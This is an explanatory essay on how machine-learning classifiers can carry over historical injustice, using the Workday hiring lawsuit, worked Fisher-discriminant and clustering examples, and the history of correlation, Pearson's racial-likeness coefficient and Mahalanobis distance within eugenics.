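# Pattern discrimination in machine learning and how sorting rules inherit historical injustices

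## Three meanings of "discrimination" and the vocabulary of classification

Pattern discrimination means sorting cases into classes by regularities in recorded data. Examples include a program that marks job applications "interview" or "reject" and a spam filter. The rule that assigns each case to a class is called a classifier, and in machine learning a program usually derives it from past examples. When the cases are people, "discrimination" also has its everyday meaning of treating people wrongly because of the group they belong to. Critics of such systems argue that the two meanings are connected, and that a rule that only separates classes can carry old injustices into new decisions.

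Employers commonly use software to screen job applicants. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a California company that sells human-resources software used for this purpose, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday calls the claims false. In June 2026, a federal judge let most of the suit go forward but did not decide whether the software did what Mobley alleges.

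Nobody in the case disputes that the software tells applicants apart. Employers pay for it to do that.

### Three senses of one word

In statistics, to discriminate is to tell classes apart, and a formula that combines measurements to do this is called a discriminant. R. A. Fisher published the best-known one in 1936. Every useful classifier discriminates, because a screening program that gave every applicant the same answer would be worthless. *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives the example of a classifier that predicts "no fatal accident" for everybody, which is almost always right but gives no information about risk. The textbook's *Introduction* offers a reason to want classifiers that discriminate in this sense, citing a 2002 study of lending in which automated underwriting was both more accurate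 and less racially disparate.

In the moral sense, discrimination means treating people wrongly, or wrongfully disadvantaging them, because of a social group they belong to. The phrase "unjust discrimination" distinguishes this from the statistical sense. Not every arbitrary rule discriminates in this way. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan tie the idea to "socially salient categories" that have served in the past as grounds for unjustified and systematically adverse treatment. Their example is Amazon's free same-day delivery. A 2016 investigation found that in many US cities, the share of Black residents whose neighbourhood qualified was less than half the share of white residents. Barocas and colleagues remark that favouring ZIP codes ending in an odd digit would not have caused a similar outcry.

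United States law recognises two forms of discrimination, which do not correspond exactly to the moral sense of the word. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, forbids an employer to refuse to hire a person "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019) describes this doctrine with the words "formal" and "intentional". Discrimination is formal when an employer has the software deduct points from women, and intentional when an employer searches for innocent-looking criteria in order to keep women out.

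Disparate impact covers a neutral-looking rule that burdens a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not the harm was intended. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a suit by Black employees at a generating plant where the company required a high school diploma or a pass in intelligence tests. According to FindLaw's summary, those requirements were not meant to measure anyone's ability to learn a particular job. Congress wrote a test for such cases into Title VII in 1991. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The complaint can still succeed if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative practice. Business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. In June 2026 the Justice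 Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that this opinion does not amend Title VII.

Workday's public reply addresses the two doctrines separately. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), the company says its technology looks "only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This answers a charge of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact, which presupposes a rule that is neutral on its face. Workday responds to the second charge by saying that it tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups.

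### Apprich's thesis

In his introduction to *Pattern Discrimination* (2018), a collection of essays with Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, Florian Cramer and Hito Steyerl, the media theorist Clemens Apprich traces "discrimination" to the Latin *discriminare*, to separate or distinguish. He dates the political sense to the late nineteenth century, when, in parallel with racist ideology, the word came to mean prejudicial treatment of individuals based on a social category. Computer science kept the older meaning in the term "pattern discrimination", which Apprich defines as "the imposition of identity on input data" to filter information from it. He argues that drawing and applying patterns is "far from being a neutral process" and is in itself highly political.

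Apprich's word "imposition" implies that whoever does the sorting supplies the identity, whereas a statistician would say that the classes already exist and the method looks for a boundary between them. Which description fits depends on the classes. Ripe and unripe tomatoes differ whether or not anyone sorts them, but nothing in a job application marks the applicant as a "good employee" until somebody decides what that means, so Apprich's wording seems better there.

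Meson press advertises its book by Apprich and colleagues with the strongest version of the thesis, that AI algorithms create bias and practise racial exclusion "by recognizing patterns". This is false as a statement about all pattern recognition, since the tomato sorter excludes no people. Apprich is more careful in his closing essay. He grants that filtering information from data is an essential part of human and nonhuman cognition, and asks "how and to what extent" the patterns rest on racist, sexist and classist beliefs. The answer can differ from one system to the next, and evidence can bear on it.

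One could test the thesis by taking a classifier that wrongly disadvantages some group, keeping the procedure that finds the boundary, and repairing everything else: the classes, the records it learned from, and the employer's use of its output. If the disadvantage disappears, the procedure only transmitted an injustice from elsewhere. If it remains, telling classes apart is itself part of the wrong. The weaker claim that human choices always enter the process and affect who gets the job hardly needs a test. Even Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who write as computer scientists, say that measuring people requires subjective decisions.

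### The vocabulary, with job applicants

Loose terminology has made this debate needlessly hard. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) complain of "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation" in the research on fair prediction. In *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, Barocas also found "striking inconsistencies" among the fears of commentators who all used the word "discrimination".

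Suppose a firm wants a classifier to predict which applicants for sales jobs will be good employees, and it has records of 2,000 past employees. Each recorded measurement that the classifier uses as input, such as years of experience, college attended or the longest gap between jobs, is a feature. The records don't directly show who was a good employee, so the firm uses a stand-in, such as a favourable first annual review. This stand-in is the target variable, and each past employee's value on it, favourable or not, is that person's label. The 2,000 records with their labels make up the training set, from which a learning algorithm produces the classifier.

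Write *X* for a person's features and *Y* for the target variable, with *Y* = 1 for a favourable review and *Y* = 0 otherwise. Classifiers commonly work in two steps. They compute a score, ideally the probability of a favourable review among people with the same features,

*r*(*x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*),

and then pass the applicant if *r*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. Where the threshold belongs depends on what mistakes cost. Let interviewing an unsuitable person cost *a* and missing a suitable one cost *b*. Passing an applicant with score *r* then costs (1 − *r*)*a* on average, and rejecting the same applicant costs *rb*, so passing is cheaper whenever *r* > *a*/(*a* + *b*). Equal costs put the threshold at 1/2. If missing a good hire is four times as bad as a wasted interview, it drops to 1/5. The training set contains neither *a* nor *b*. Someone at the firm has to choose them.

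The firm may leave protected attributes out of *X*, as Workday says it does, but other features can still serve as proxies, which carry information about an attribute the classifier does not use. The judge in the Workday case refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that many features, each only faintly correlated with group membership, can together predict it with high accuracy.

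The last term is the base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome in question. If 300 of 1,000 applicants would earn a favourable review, the base rate among them is 30%. With invented figures, the firm's decisions about those applicants might turn out like this:

| | Would earn a favourable review (300) | Would not (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier passes (320) | 240 true positives | 80 false positives |
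| Classifier rejects (680) | 60 false negatives | 620 true negatives |

The classifier classifies 860 of the 1,000 people correctly, an accuracy of 86%, but rejecting everybody would be right 70% of the time. Its true positive rate is 240/300, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 80/700, about 11%. Of the 320 people it passes, 240 do well, a positive predictive value of 75%. Most statistical measures of fairness compare rates like these between groups.

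Which error harms the person being classified depends on the setting. In hiring, a false negative denies a suitable person a job, while a false positive benefits the applicant. When a risk score wrongly marks a defendant as dangerous, the false positive harms the defendant. A hiring firm also cannot fill in the bottom row of the table, because nobody reviews the work of people it turned away.

### Four places where past injustice can enter

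One place is the method, the procedure that finds the boundary. A procedure that minimises total error will fit a large group more closely than a small one because the large group contributes more errors. Barocas and Selbst (2015) gave the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission an example in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. If a firm's few excellent older employees have different backgrounds from its many excellent younger ones, the program is unlikely to learn to give weight to what distinguishes the older ones. One could equally blame the skewed sample, since more records of older employees would help.

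People fix some categories before training starts, such as the line between good employees and others or the boxes for race and sex on a form, and the algorithm takes them as given. Barocas and Selbst stress that reasonable people will disagree about what "good" should mean, and that the choice of definition can put protected groups at a greater or lesser disadvantage. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan make a similar point about "creditworthiness", which they describe as a construct of the lending business, not a property that people have or lack.

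Recorded outcomes can also reflect discrimination. If a firm has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a program trained on those decisions may reject them too. Performance reviews carry the prejudices of the managers who wrote them. Even sales figures, which look like an improvement, can be biased, because customers may buy more readily from some people than from others and the sales floor may be hostile to some of the staff.

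Finally, people can use even an accurate result unjustly. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software estimated how soon employees would quit. The distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are segregated, distance can also track race, so Evolv took it out, though other companies kept it. The objection is to turning people away for living where segregation has left them, not to the prediction itself. Barocas and Selbst admit that there is no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be to warrant concern.

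A rule can have a problem in one of these places and not in another. In a hypothetical example, two colleges, North and South, have each sent the firm 100 employees. North's graduates are mostly white and South's mostly Black. From each college, 50 people do the job well. Managers give favourable reviews to all 50 from North but to only 30 of the 50 from South, and to no one else. Using college as its only feature, the program scores North graduates 0.5 and South graduates 0.3. At a threshold of 0.4, it passes every applicant from North and none from South.

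The procedure has made no error, since its scores match the recorded rates exactly, and a statistician would find no bias in them as estimates of the target variable. The category, doing the job well, is also sensible. The problem is entirely in 20 wrong labels. It would be hard to detect, because a firm that checked the rule against its own reviews would find that the rule predicts them. With correct labels, the same procedure would give both colleges 0.5 and pass everybody. A recruiter could still require 0.4 of white applicants and 0.6 of Black applicants, which would be disparate treatment even though the scores were accurate.

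The strong form of Apprich's thesis fails in this example, because the disadvantage disappears while the method stays the same. Someone who shares Apprich's view could fairly reply that the firm has no list of the 50 South graduates who really did well. It knows its staff through the reviews, so nobody there could run the repaired version, and "the method on its own" is an abstraction. The strength of this reply depends on the outcome being predicted. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think one can directly measure whether a defendant appeared in court, but not whether an employee was good.

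## How a linear discriminant separates two groups

The linear discriminant is the oldest widely used method for learning a classifier, and it is simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easy to see what the data and the user each contribute. It combines several measurements of each case into one score that keeps two groups of cases as far apart as possible. Fisher (1936) introduced it in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* to tell species of iris apart by the size of their flowers.

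### Deriving the weights

Suppose a firm has *p* measurements on each past employee and has sorted those employees into good ones and others. Write *x* for the list of one person's measurements and *w* for a list of weights, one per measurement. The person's score is the weighted sum

*w*ᵀ*x* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₚ*x*ₚ.

The firm has to choose *w*. Useful weights put the average scores of the two groups far apart. Let *d* be the list of differences between the group means, so that the average scores differ by *w*ᵀ*d*. This gap is no guide on its own, since doubling every weight doubles it. Fisher therefore compared it with the spread of scores inside the groups. Let *S* be the within-group covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each measurement around its own group's mean, and its other entries record how strongly each pair of measurements rises and falls together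 inside the groups. The scores then have a within-group variance of *w*ᵀ*Sw*, and the quantity to maximise is

*J*(*w*) = (*w*ᵀ*d*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Sw*).

Doubling the weights now multiplies the top and the bottom by four and changes nothing.

At the maximum the derivative of *J* is zero, which gives

(*w*ᵀ*Sw*) *d* = (*w*ᵀ*d*) *Sw*.

Both expressions in brackets are single numbers, so *Sw* must be a multiple of *d*. Multiplying by the inverse matrix *S*⁻¹ gives Fisher's answer:

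*w* is proportional to *S*⁻¹*d*.

If the measurements are uncorrelated within the groups, each weight is the difference in means divided by the variance. A measurement counts for more when the groups differ a lot on it and people within a group differ little. If the measurements are correlated, the inverse matrix adjusts for the overlap, so that two measurements with the same information do not count twice. A measurement can then get a weight of zero even if the groups differ on it. The largest value *J* can take, *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*, is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a measure with roots in the study of skulls and Indian castes.

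To turn scores into decisions the firm needs a threshold. The natural starting point is halfway between the two average scores, *c* = *w*ᵀ(*m*₁ + *m*₀)/2, where *m*₁ is the list of means for good employees and *m*₀ the list for the others. The midpoint is the best choice if both groups are equally common, both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the measurements follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix in each group. Otherwise the threshold moves. With *a* and *b* again for the costs of a wasted interview and a missed good hire, and weights exactly equal to *S*⁻¹*d*, the firm should pass an applicant when

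*w*ᵀ*x* > *c* + ln(*a*/*b*) + ln(*π*₀/*π*₁),

where *π*₁ and *π*₀ are the shares of suitable and unsuitable people among applicants. If *b* is four times *a*, the threshold drops by ln 4, about 1.39. The weights stay the same.

### The iris flowers

The botanist Edgar Anderson collected 50 flowers from each of three species, *Iris setosa*, *versicolor* and *virginica*, and recorded the length and width of a sepal and a petal from each flower. The species differ most obviously in their petals, which average 1.46 cm long in *setosa*, 4.26 cm in *versicolor* and 5.55 cm in *virginica*.

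With three groups there are several differences of means, so the usual modern procedure is to find the score that varies most between the three species relative to its variation within them. Statisticians call this score the first canonical variate, and they assign each flower to the species with the nearest average score. Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, finds that this rule misclassifies two of the 150 flowers, numbers 73 and 84, both versicolor that it assigns to virginica. With only the sepal measurements, it misclassifies 30. These counts are somewhat optimistic because the rule was tested on the same flowers used to fit it.

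Fisher did not have this procedure in 1936, so he used a genetic hypothesis instead, that versicolor should differ twice as much from setosa as from virginica. This gave him a single comparison to maximise. According to Mardia, Fisher's score also misclassifies two flowers, numbers 71 and 84. The formula in the original example therefore already included a theory about the classes, and the theory was a rather good one. The flowers became a standard test for new classifiers, and the description file of the *Iris Plants Database* (1988) calls the publications that use them "too many to mention".

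### An invented variable

Two years later, Fisher (1938), in *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, showed that ordinary regression gives the same weights. Regression finds the weighted sum of measurements that best predicts a recorded quantity, such as yield from rainfall and temperature. A discriminant predicts group membership, so Fisher invented a quantity to represent it. He gave every member of one group the value *N*₂/(*N*₁ + *N*₂) and every member of the other the value −*N*₁/(*N*₁ + *N*₂), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the groups. For groups of equal size, these values are +½ and −½. Regressing this variable on the measurements gives weights proportional to *S*⁻¹*d*.

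This is surprising at first, because regression works with the total covariance matrix *T*, which describes how the measurements vary over everybody, with no regard to groups. But *T* differs from *S* only by a multiple of *dd*ᵀ, the table of products of the mean differences. If *Sw* = *d*, then

*Tw* = *Sw* + *k* *d*(*d*ᵀ*w*) = (1 + *k* *d*ᵀ*w*) *d*

for some number *k*, so *Tw* is a multiple of *d* as well. One can therefore use either matrix and get the same proportions.

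The groups enter the calculation only through the made-up column of values, so whoever fills in that column supplies the classes before any fitting starts. Fisher acknowledged this, writing that the function separates "any chosen classes" and giving as examples species, the two sexes, and plants with more or less desirable offspring. The arithmetic is the same for species as for desirability, although botanists did not invent the difference between setosa and virginica for the calculation, whereas which offspring are desirable depends on what the breeder wants.

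### Grouping the same people in two ways

Take 16 past employees with two measurements each, a written test and a practical work trial, both in points above or below the average. The firm could define a good employee as someone with high sales or as someone who stayed for two years. The figures here are invented:

| Written test | Work trial | Employees | High sales | Stayed two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
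| +2 | +1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | +1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| −2 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each definition picks out eight of the 16. The total covariance matrix is the same under both, since it ignores the groups. The test has a variance of 2, the trial has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

*T* = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], with inverse *T*⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

High sellers average 1 on the test and 0.5 on the trial, and the others average −1 and −0.5. The means differ by (2, 1), so the weights are proportional to

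(1×2 − 1×1, −1×2 + 2×1) = (1, 0).

People who stayed average 0.5 on both measurements and people who left average −0.5 on both. The means differ by (1, 1), and the weights are proportional to

(1×1 − 1×1, −1×1 + 2×1) = (0, 1).

Only the written test counts if the firm wants high sales, and only the work trial counts if it wants people who stay. Suppose one applicant scores +2 on the test and −1 on the trial, and another scores −2 and +1. The sales rule passes the first and rejects the second, while the rule for staying does the reverse, even though both use the same measurements and the statistics are correct. If applicants from poor schools tend to do worse than others on written tests but equally well in the trial, their chances depend on whether the firm defined a good employee by sales or by staying.

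A measure can get zero weight even when the two groups differ on it. High sellers also did better on the trial, by a full point on average, but the table shows that their test scores explain this whole difference. Among the eight people with an average test score, half of those with a good trial were high sellers, and so were half of those with a bad one. Similarly, three out of four people with a good trial stayed, whatever their test score.

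A firm can define its classes however it likes, but its measurements don't predict every definition equally well. Fisher's regression also gives the share of the variation in the invented variable that the measurements account for. That share is one half when the classes are defined by sales and one quarter when they are defined by staying. For setosa against versicolor, the figures in Fisher's 1938 paper imply about 96%.

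### What modern classifiers keep

Most classifiers today are far more complicated than Fisher's, but they still contain part of his construction. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes the standard deep neural network for classifying images. Many layers turn a picture *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*), the network's own features. The final layer is linear, like Fisher's score. It computes a weighted sum of those features for each class, adds a constant, and picks the class with the largest result.

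Training adjusts the weights in all the layers to minimise a loss function, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the network gives to the label somebody supplied. The loss is small when the network gives the supplied labels high probability, whether or not those labels make sense. The user can still choose a threshold for acting on the output based on how serious each kind of mistake is, as the hiring firm did.

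Papyan and colleagues restate a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe that, for fixed features, the final layer that minimises squared error is Fisher's discriminant with the total covariance matrix in place of the within-group one. For two classes, this replacement leaves the proportions of the weights unchanged, by the 1938 argument.

Unlike Fisher's discriminant, a neural network need not be linear in the original measurements, because the layers before the last can bend and combine the inputs in almost any way. A network also develops its own features during training to separate the classes it has been given, whereas Anderson chose to measure sepals and petals before Fisher did his analysis. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the ratio of variability within classes to variability between them, the inverse of Fisher's criterion, falls progressively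 from layer to layer in trained networks.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven image collections, and continued training after the networks had learned practically all the training labels. The features of pictures with the same label drew together towards their class mean. The class means moved towards equal distances from one another, and the network came to choose, in effect, the class with the nearest mean. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means, measured from their common centre, approached −1/(*C* − 1), which is −1/9 for ten classes. In one collection, whose ten classes include cats, dogs and trucks, the mean for cats is, in the limit, as far from the mean for dogs as from the mean for trucks.

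The spacing therefore comes from the list of classes, not from how much the things in the pictures resemble each other. In the employee example, the choice of classes decided which of two existing measurements counted, but in a deep network it also shapes the measurements. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), which looks for the same pattern in language models, lists equally large classes and noise-free labels among the conditions for this exact geometry, and most records about people satisfy neither.

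### Clustering

Fisher's discriminant and the networks above are supervised classifiers, which are trained on data with class labels. Clustering methods use no labels and group the data by the measurements alone. They might seem to answer the complaint about stipulated classes, since nobody assigns people to groups beforehand.

The best-known method, *k*-means, picks *k* central points and assigns each case to one of them to minimize the sum of squared distances. Applied to the 16 employees with *k* = 2, it puts the eight people with good trials in one group and the eight with bad trials in the other. This division matches neither high sales nor staying. With *k* = 4, it returns the four rows of the table. If the firm halves the trial scores to +0.5 and −0.5, the best division into two separates the four best test-takers or, equally well, the four worst from the other 12. (Fisher's discriminant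 would not be affected, because the weight on the trial would double to compensate.) Somebody still has to choose the features, the measure of distance and the number of clusters.

Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that these choices depend on what the clusters are for and that there is no single right answer. Someone who wants one picture to represent each group in an image library needs clusters whose members all lie near a centre. A biologist delimiting species may need clusters that stretch over large distances, because members of one species can differ greatly in size or geographical distribution. Hennig lists 13 properties that people might want from clusters and shows that some conflict on the same data. On this view, clustering still depends on the user's decisions, but they are made at a different stage and are perhaps easier to overlook.

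### Are some groupings simply there?

A defender of classification could object that sales targets and lengths of service are an easy case, and that other classes are real and any sensible method would recover them. *Onset of a conceptual outline map* (2023) quotes Plato's version of this idea, that one should divide things "where the natural joints are", unlike a bad carver.

Some groups do differ in ways that a discriminant can detect. In Mardia's plots, setosa does not overlap with the other two irises, so almost any reasonable method would separate it. Arbitrary classes tend to fail in practice. If a firm assigned its past employees to two groups by tossing a coin, the measurements would differ between the groups only by chance, and Fisher recommended Harold Hotelling's significance test for detecting this. The networks of Papyan and colleagues learned nearly all their training labels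 on every collection, but their accuracy on new pictures ranged from over 99% for handwritten digits to between 50% and 65% for a reduced sample of ImageNet, a much more varied set of photographs. Hennig, a constructivist about categories, accepts that some distinctions seem "impossible to escape" when people confront a reality outside their control.

But the objection holds only if real classes match the groups that can be recovered from the data, and often they don't. Versicolor and virginica are separate species of iris, but their measurements overlap. Biologists often define a species by interbreeding, which can't be determined from petal measurements. Hennig gives the example of an attitude survey in which male and female are meaningful categories, but men and women may not differ significantly in their answers, let alone form two clusters.

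A program can separate two classes accurately even where there is no gap between them, which matters especially when it classifies people. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) illustrates this with artificial data in which two labelled classes make up one dense cluster. A line through the middle of the cluster can still divide the labels well. In *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) examined how common such mismatches are in practice. They ran nine clustering techniques on each of 96 labelled datasets and used the best agreement between clusters and labels to estimate how well the classes matched real groups in the data. They also trained eight kinds of classifier on each dataset. If accurate classification were good evidence of separate groups, both methods should have ranked the datasets in nearly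 the same order. The best classifier's accuracy had a rank correlation with the clustering results of only 0.45 to 0.62, depending on how agreement is scored, where 1 would mean an identical order. Measures that Jeon and colleagues designed to assess how well classes match clusters reached 0.72 to 0.90.

The standard in that comparison is also a set of clustering methods, which involve choices of their own, so the comparison cannot establish which groups are real. It does show that high accuracy is weak evidence for a natural division. To argue that a class is more than a definition someone chose, one needs evidence from outside the classifier, such as biologists' knowledge of which plants interbreed. For many classes of people, such evidence is disputed. Marx defined social classes by ownership of the means of production, and Hennig points out that one could also use occupation, education,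 wealth or who mixes with whom. Each choice of variables would produce different classes, and one could train a classifier on any of them.

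## The origins of these methods in race science and eugenics, and whether origins matter

Fisher's iris paper came out in 1936 in the *Annals of Eugenics*, a journal the statistician Karl Pearson had founded in 1925. Eugenics aimed to improve a population by influencing who has children. Fisher supported it, as Pearson and Francis Galton had before him. He opened the paper with two earlier uses of his method, both on human bones. E. S. Martin had used it to tell male jawbones from female ones, and Mildred Barnard had looked for the combination of skull measurements that changed most steadily across Egyptian skulls of different dates. Some critics of machine learning think this history explains what is wrong with automated sorting today. Judging that claim requires knowing what the early statisticians were trying to do.

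### Galton and correlation

Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, came to correlation through heredity. He wanted measurements of parents and their grown children, could not get enough of them, and turned to sweet peas. *Notes on the History of Correlation* (Pearson, 1920) quotes Galton's later admission that he cared "only for the seeds as means of throwing light on heredity in man". He sorted parent seeds by size and found that their offspring differed from the average by only about a third as much as the parents did. In an 1877 lecture he called this "reversion", whose initial, *r*, still stands for the correlation coefficient. He then offered prizes for family records and found the same pattern in human height.

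The general method came in 1888, when Galton, in *Co-relations and their Measurement, chiefly from Anthropometric Data*, analysed the measurements of about 350 men from his laboratory in South Kensington. Among them were stature and the cubit, the distance from the elbow to the tip of the middle finger. In inches the relation between the two looks lopsided. A man whose cubit is one inch above the middle value is on average 2.5 inches taller than the middle height, whereas an extra inch of height goes with only 0.26 inches of cubit. Galton therefore gave each measurement its own unit, half the distance between the upper and lower quartiles, which was 1.75 inches for stature and 0.56 for the cubit. In these units a deviation of 1 in either measurement went with an average deviation of 0.8 in the other. That shared figure is the correlation. Statisticians now use the standard deviation as the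 unit and write

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*σ*ₓ*σ*ᵧ),

where the covariance on top is the average product of the two deviations. Head length and head breadth had a correlation of 0.45 in Galton's data, and head length and stature only 0.35.

The 1888 paper is not about race. Galton warned that his subject had "nothing whatever to do" with the average proportions of limbs in different races, since an average ratio does not show how closely two lengths vary together. He did have a policing problem in mind, and later said it was the problem he had first set out to solve. The French authorities identified criminals by Alphonse Bertillon's system of body measurements, which works less well if the measurements are correlated, because a long cubit (the length from elbow to fingertip) adds little information about a man already known to be tall. Zorich, in *Francis Galton December 1888*, concludes from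 Galton's writings that he reached the correlation coefficient gradually while working on other projects.

Part of the mathematics predates eugenics. The method of least squares, which fits a formula by minimising squared errors, came from astronomy and surveying, and Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out in the 1820s how errors combine. When a surveyor calculates a position from measured angles, the errors in its two coordinates are correlated because both depend on the same angles. In 1895 Pearson credited Auguste Bravais, who extended this work in 1846, with the fundamental theorems of correlation. By 1920 he thought his own account "hopelessly incorrect". Gauss and Bravais had assumed that the things they measured were independent, so their correlations came only from the geometry. Neither had asked whether two measured things, such as an arm and a leg, vary together. Pearson was not a neutral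 judge, since he was Galton's biographer and the first holder of the chair that Galton endowed. But one can check the distinction in the equations, and keeping the two problems separate seems right to both methodologists and historians.

### Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness

Pearson's laboratory at University College London spent much of the 1920s comparing collections of skulls. Anthropologists had commonly relied on a few traits, especially the cephalic index, which is the breadth of the head as a percentage of its length. Pearson wanted one number that used every available measurement. *The Lives and Afterlives of Skulls* (Clever, 2020), a history of biometric race research, describes his "coefficient of racial likeness" as an attempt to replace the judgement of the anthropologist's trained eye with a formula.

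Suppose two collections contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ skulls, with *p* measurements of each skull. For measurement *j*, let *d*ⱼ be the difference between the two averages and *σ*ⱼ the standard deviation. The coefficient is

CRL = (1/*p*) Σ [*n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂)] (*d*ⱼ/*σ*ⱼ)² − 1.

If both collections are random samples from one population, each term in the sum averages 1, so the coefficient averages 0. Higher values were supposed to mean less likeness. The standard deviations usually came from a single series of 1,800 Egyptian skulls, on the assumption that all races vary equally. The formula also treats the measurements as uncorrelated, although correlation was central to the laboratory's work. Pearson (1926) explained in *On the coefficient of racial likeness* that allowing for the correlations would take too much labour.

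Miriam Tildesley first used the formula in 1921, on 142 skulls from Burma, and by 1926 the laboratory had calculated more than 760 coefficients. Its workers read them as evidence of ancient migrations and took a high value to mean that two races had separated long ago. Pearson himself called the coefficient a stop-gap.

### Mahalanobis and the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta

Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis taught physics in Calcutta. In 1920 Nelson Annandale, director of the Zoological Survey of India, asked him to analyse measurements of Anglo-Indians, the official name for people of mixed Indian and European descent. Annandale hoped to learn how human races arise by fusion.

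Before calculating anything, Annandale and Mahalanobis removed men known to have a "Negro" or "Mongoloid" parent or grandparent, relying mainly on what the men said about their families. Annandale doubted that he had found everyone in the second group, and noted that the sample included few or no people from Calcutta's Christian slums. The remaining 200 men were chiefly clerks, engineers and overseers. In *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta*, Mahalanobis (1922) said that he was using "race" in a "statistical sense" and found that these men's heights could have come from a single homogeneous population. He also concluded that "more highly civilised races" vary more in height than the average, although the ranking of races by civilisation did not come from the height measurements.

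Mahalanobis next used Pearson's coefficient to compare about 30 castes and tribes with the Anglo-Indians and with seven castes of Bengal. His data on these 30 or so groups came from measurements published by Herbert Risley, a colonial official. The results made him suspicious of the coefficient. In the second part of the same study, he explained that it was a fair test of whether two groups differed but a poor measure of how much, because it depended too heavily on the number of people in the samples (Mahalanobis, 1931).

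The coefficient of racial likeness rises with sample size even when the difference between the groups stays the same. Suppose two groups differ by half a standard deviation on every measurement. With 20 people in each group, the factor *n*₁*n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) is 10, and the coefficient is 10 × 0.25 − 1 = 1.5. With 200 in each group, the factor is 100 and the coefficient is 24. Pearson (1928), in *Note on standardisation of method of using the coefficient of racial likeness*, advised that a value below 3 probably did not mark a real racial difference. By that rule, someone using the raw figures would count one race in the smaller study and two in the larger.

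Mahalanobis dropped the factor and called the new measure *D*². He put his case to Pearson in London in 1927, and Pearson rejected it. A year later Pearson proposed a correction for sample size after all, which Mahalanobis noted with some satisfaction.

The mature version, which Mahalanobis (1936), in *On the generalized distance in Statistics*, presented, also allows for correlation:

*D*² = *d*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*d*,

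where *d* and *S* are the mean differences and the covariance matrix from Fisher's discriminant. (Mahalanobis also divided by *p*.) Galton's figure of 0.45 for head length and breadth shows what the matrix does. If one group's heads are a standard deviation longer and also a standard deviation broader, *D*² is 2/1.45, or about 1.4. If they are longer but narrower by the same amounts, it is 2/0.55, or about 3.6. Long heads tend to be broad anyway, so a group with long, narrow heads is more unusual. Pearson's formula would treat the two cases alike.

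The comparison's findings about Calcutta are less certain. MacTutor's *Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis and Statistics* reports that it pointed to mixture mainly with people from Bengal and the Punjab, and with higher castes more often than lower ones, although Annandale had described his subjects as "not affiliated with the higher Hindu castes". But a small distance between averages shows only resemblance, which common ancestry could explain, as might diet or occupation.

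In 1938 Fisher explained how these methods are related. The statistic in Hotelling's 1931 significance test is *D*² multiplied by the sample-size factor that Mahalanobis had removed. The factor belongs in a significance test because a larger sample gives better evidence that some difference exists. *D*² estimates how far apart the groups are, and the discriminant gives the direction in which they differ most. Fisher wrote that the "shortcomings" of Pearson's coefficient had led both Hotelling and Mahalanobis to the subject. The path from measuring races to modern multivariate statistics is therefore short and well documented.

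### The dispute over Fisher

Fisher's views on race are more contested. In 2020 Gonville and Caius, his Cambridge college, decided to remove a window commemorating him, and the historian Richard Evans accused him of racism and of advocating forced sterilisation. Walter Bodmer, a geneticist and former student of Fisher's, replied with six colleagues in the journal *Heredity* in 2021. They argued that Fisher's eugenics was mainly about differences in fertility between social classes in Britain, and that he had supported only voluntary sterilisation. People confined in institutions, however, may not have been able to consent freely.

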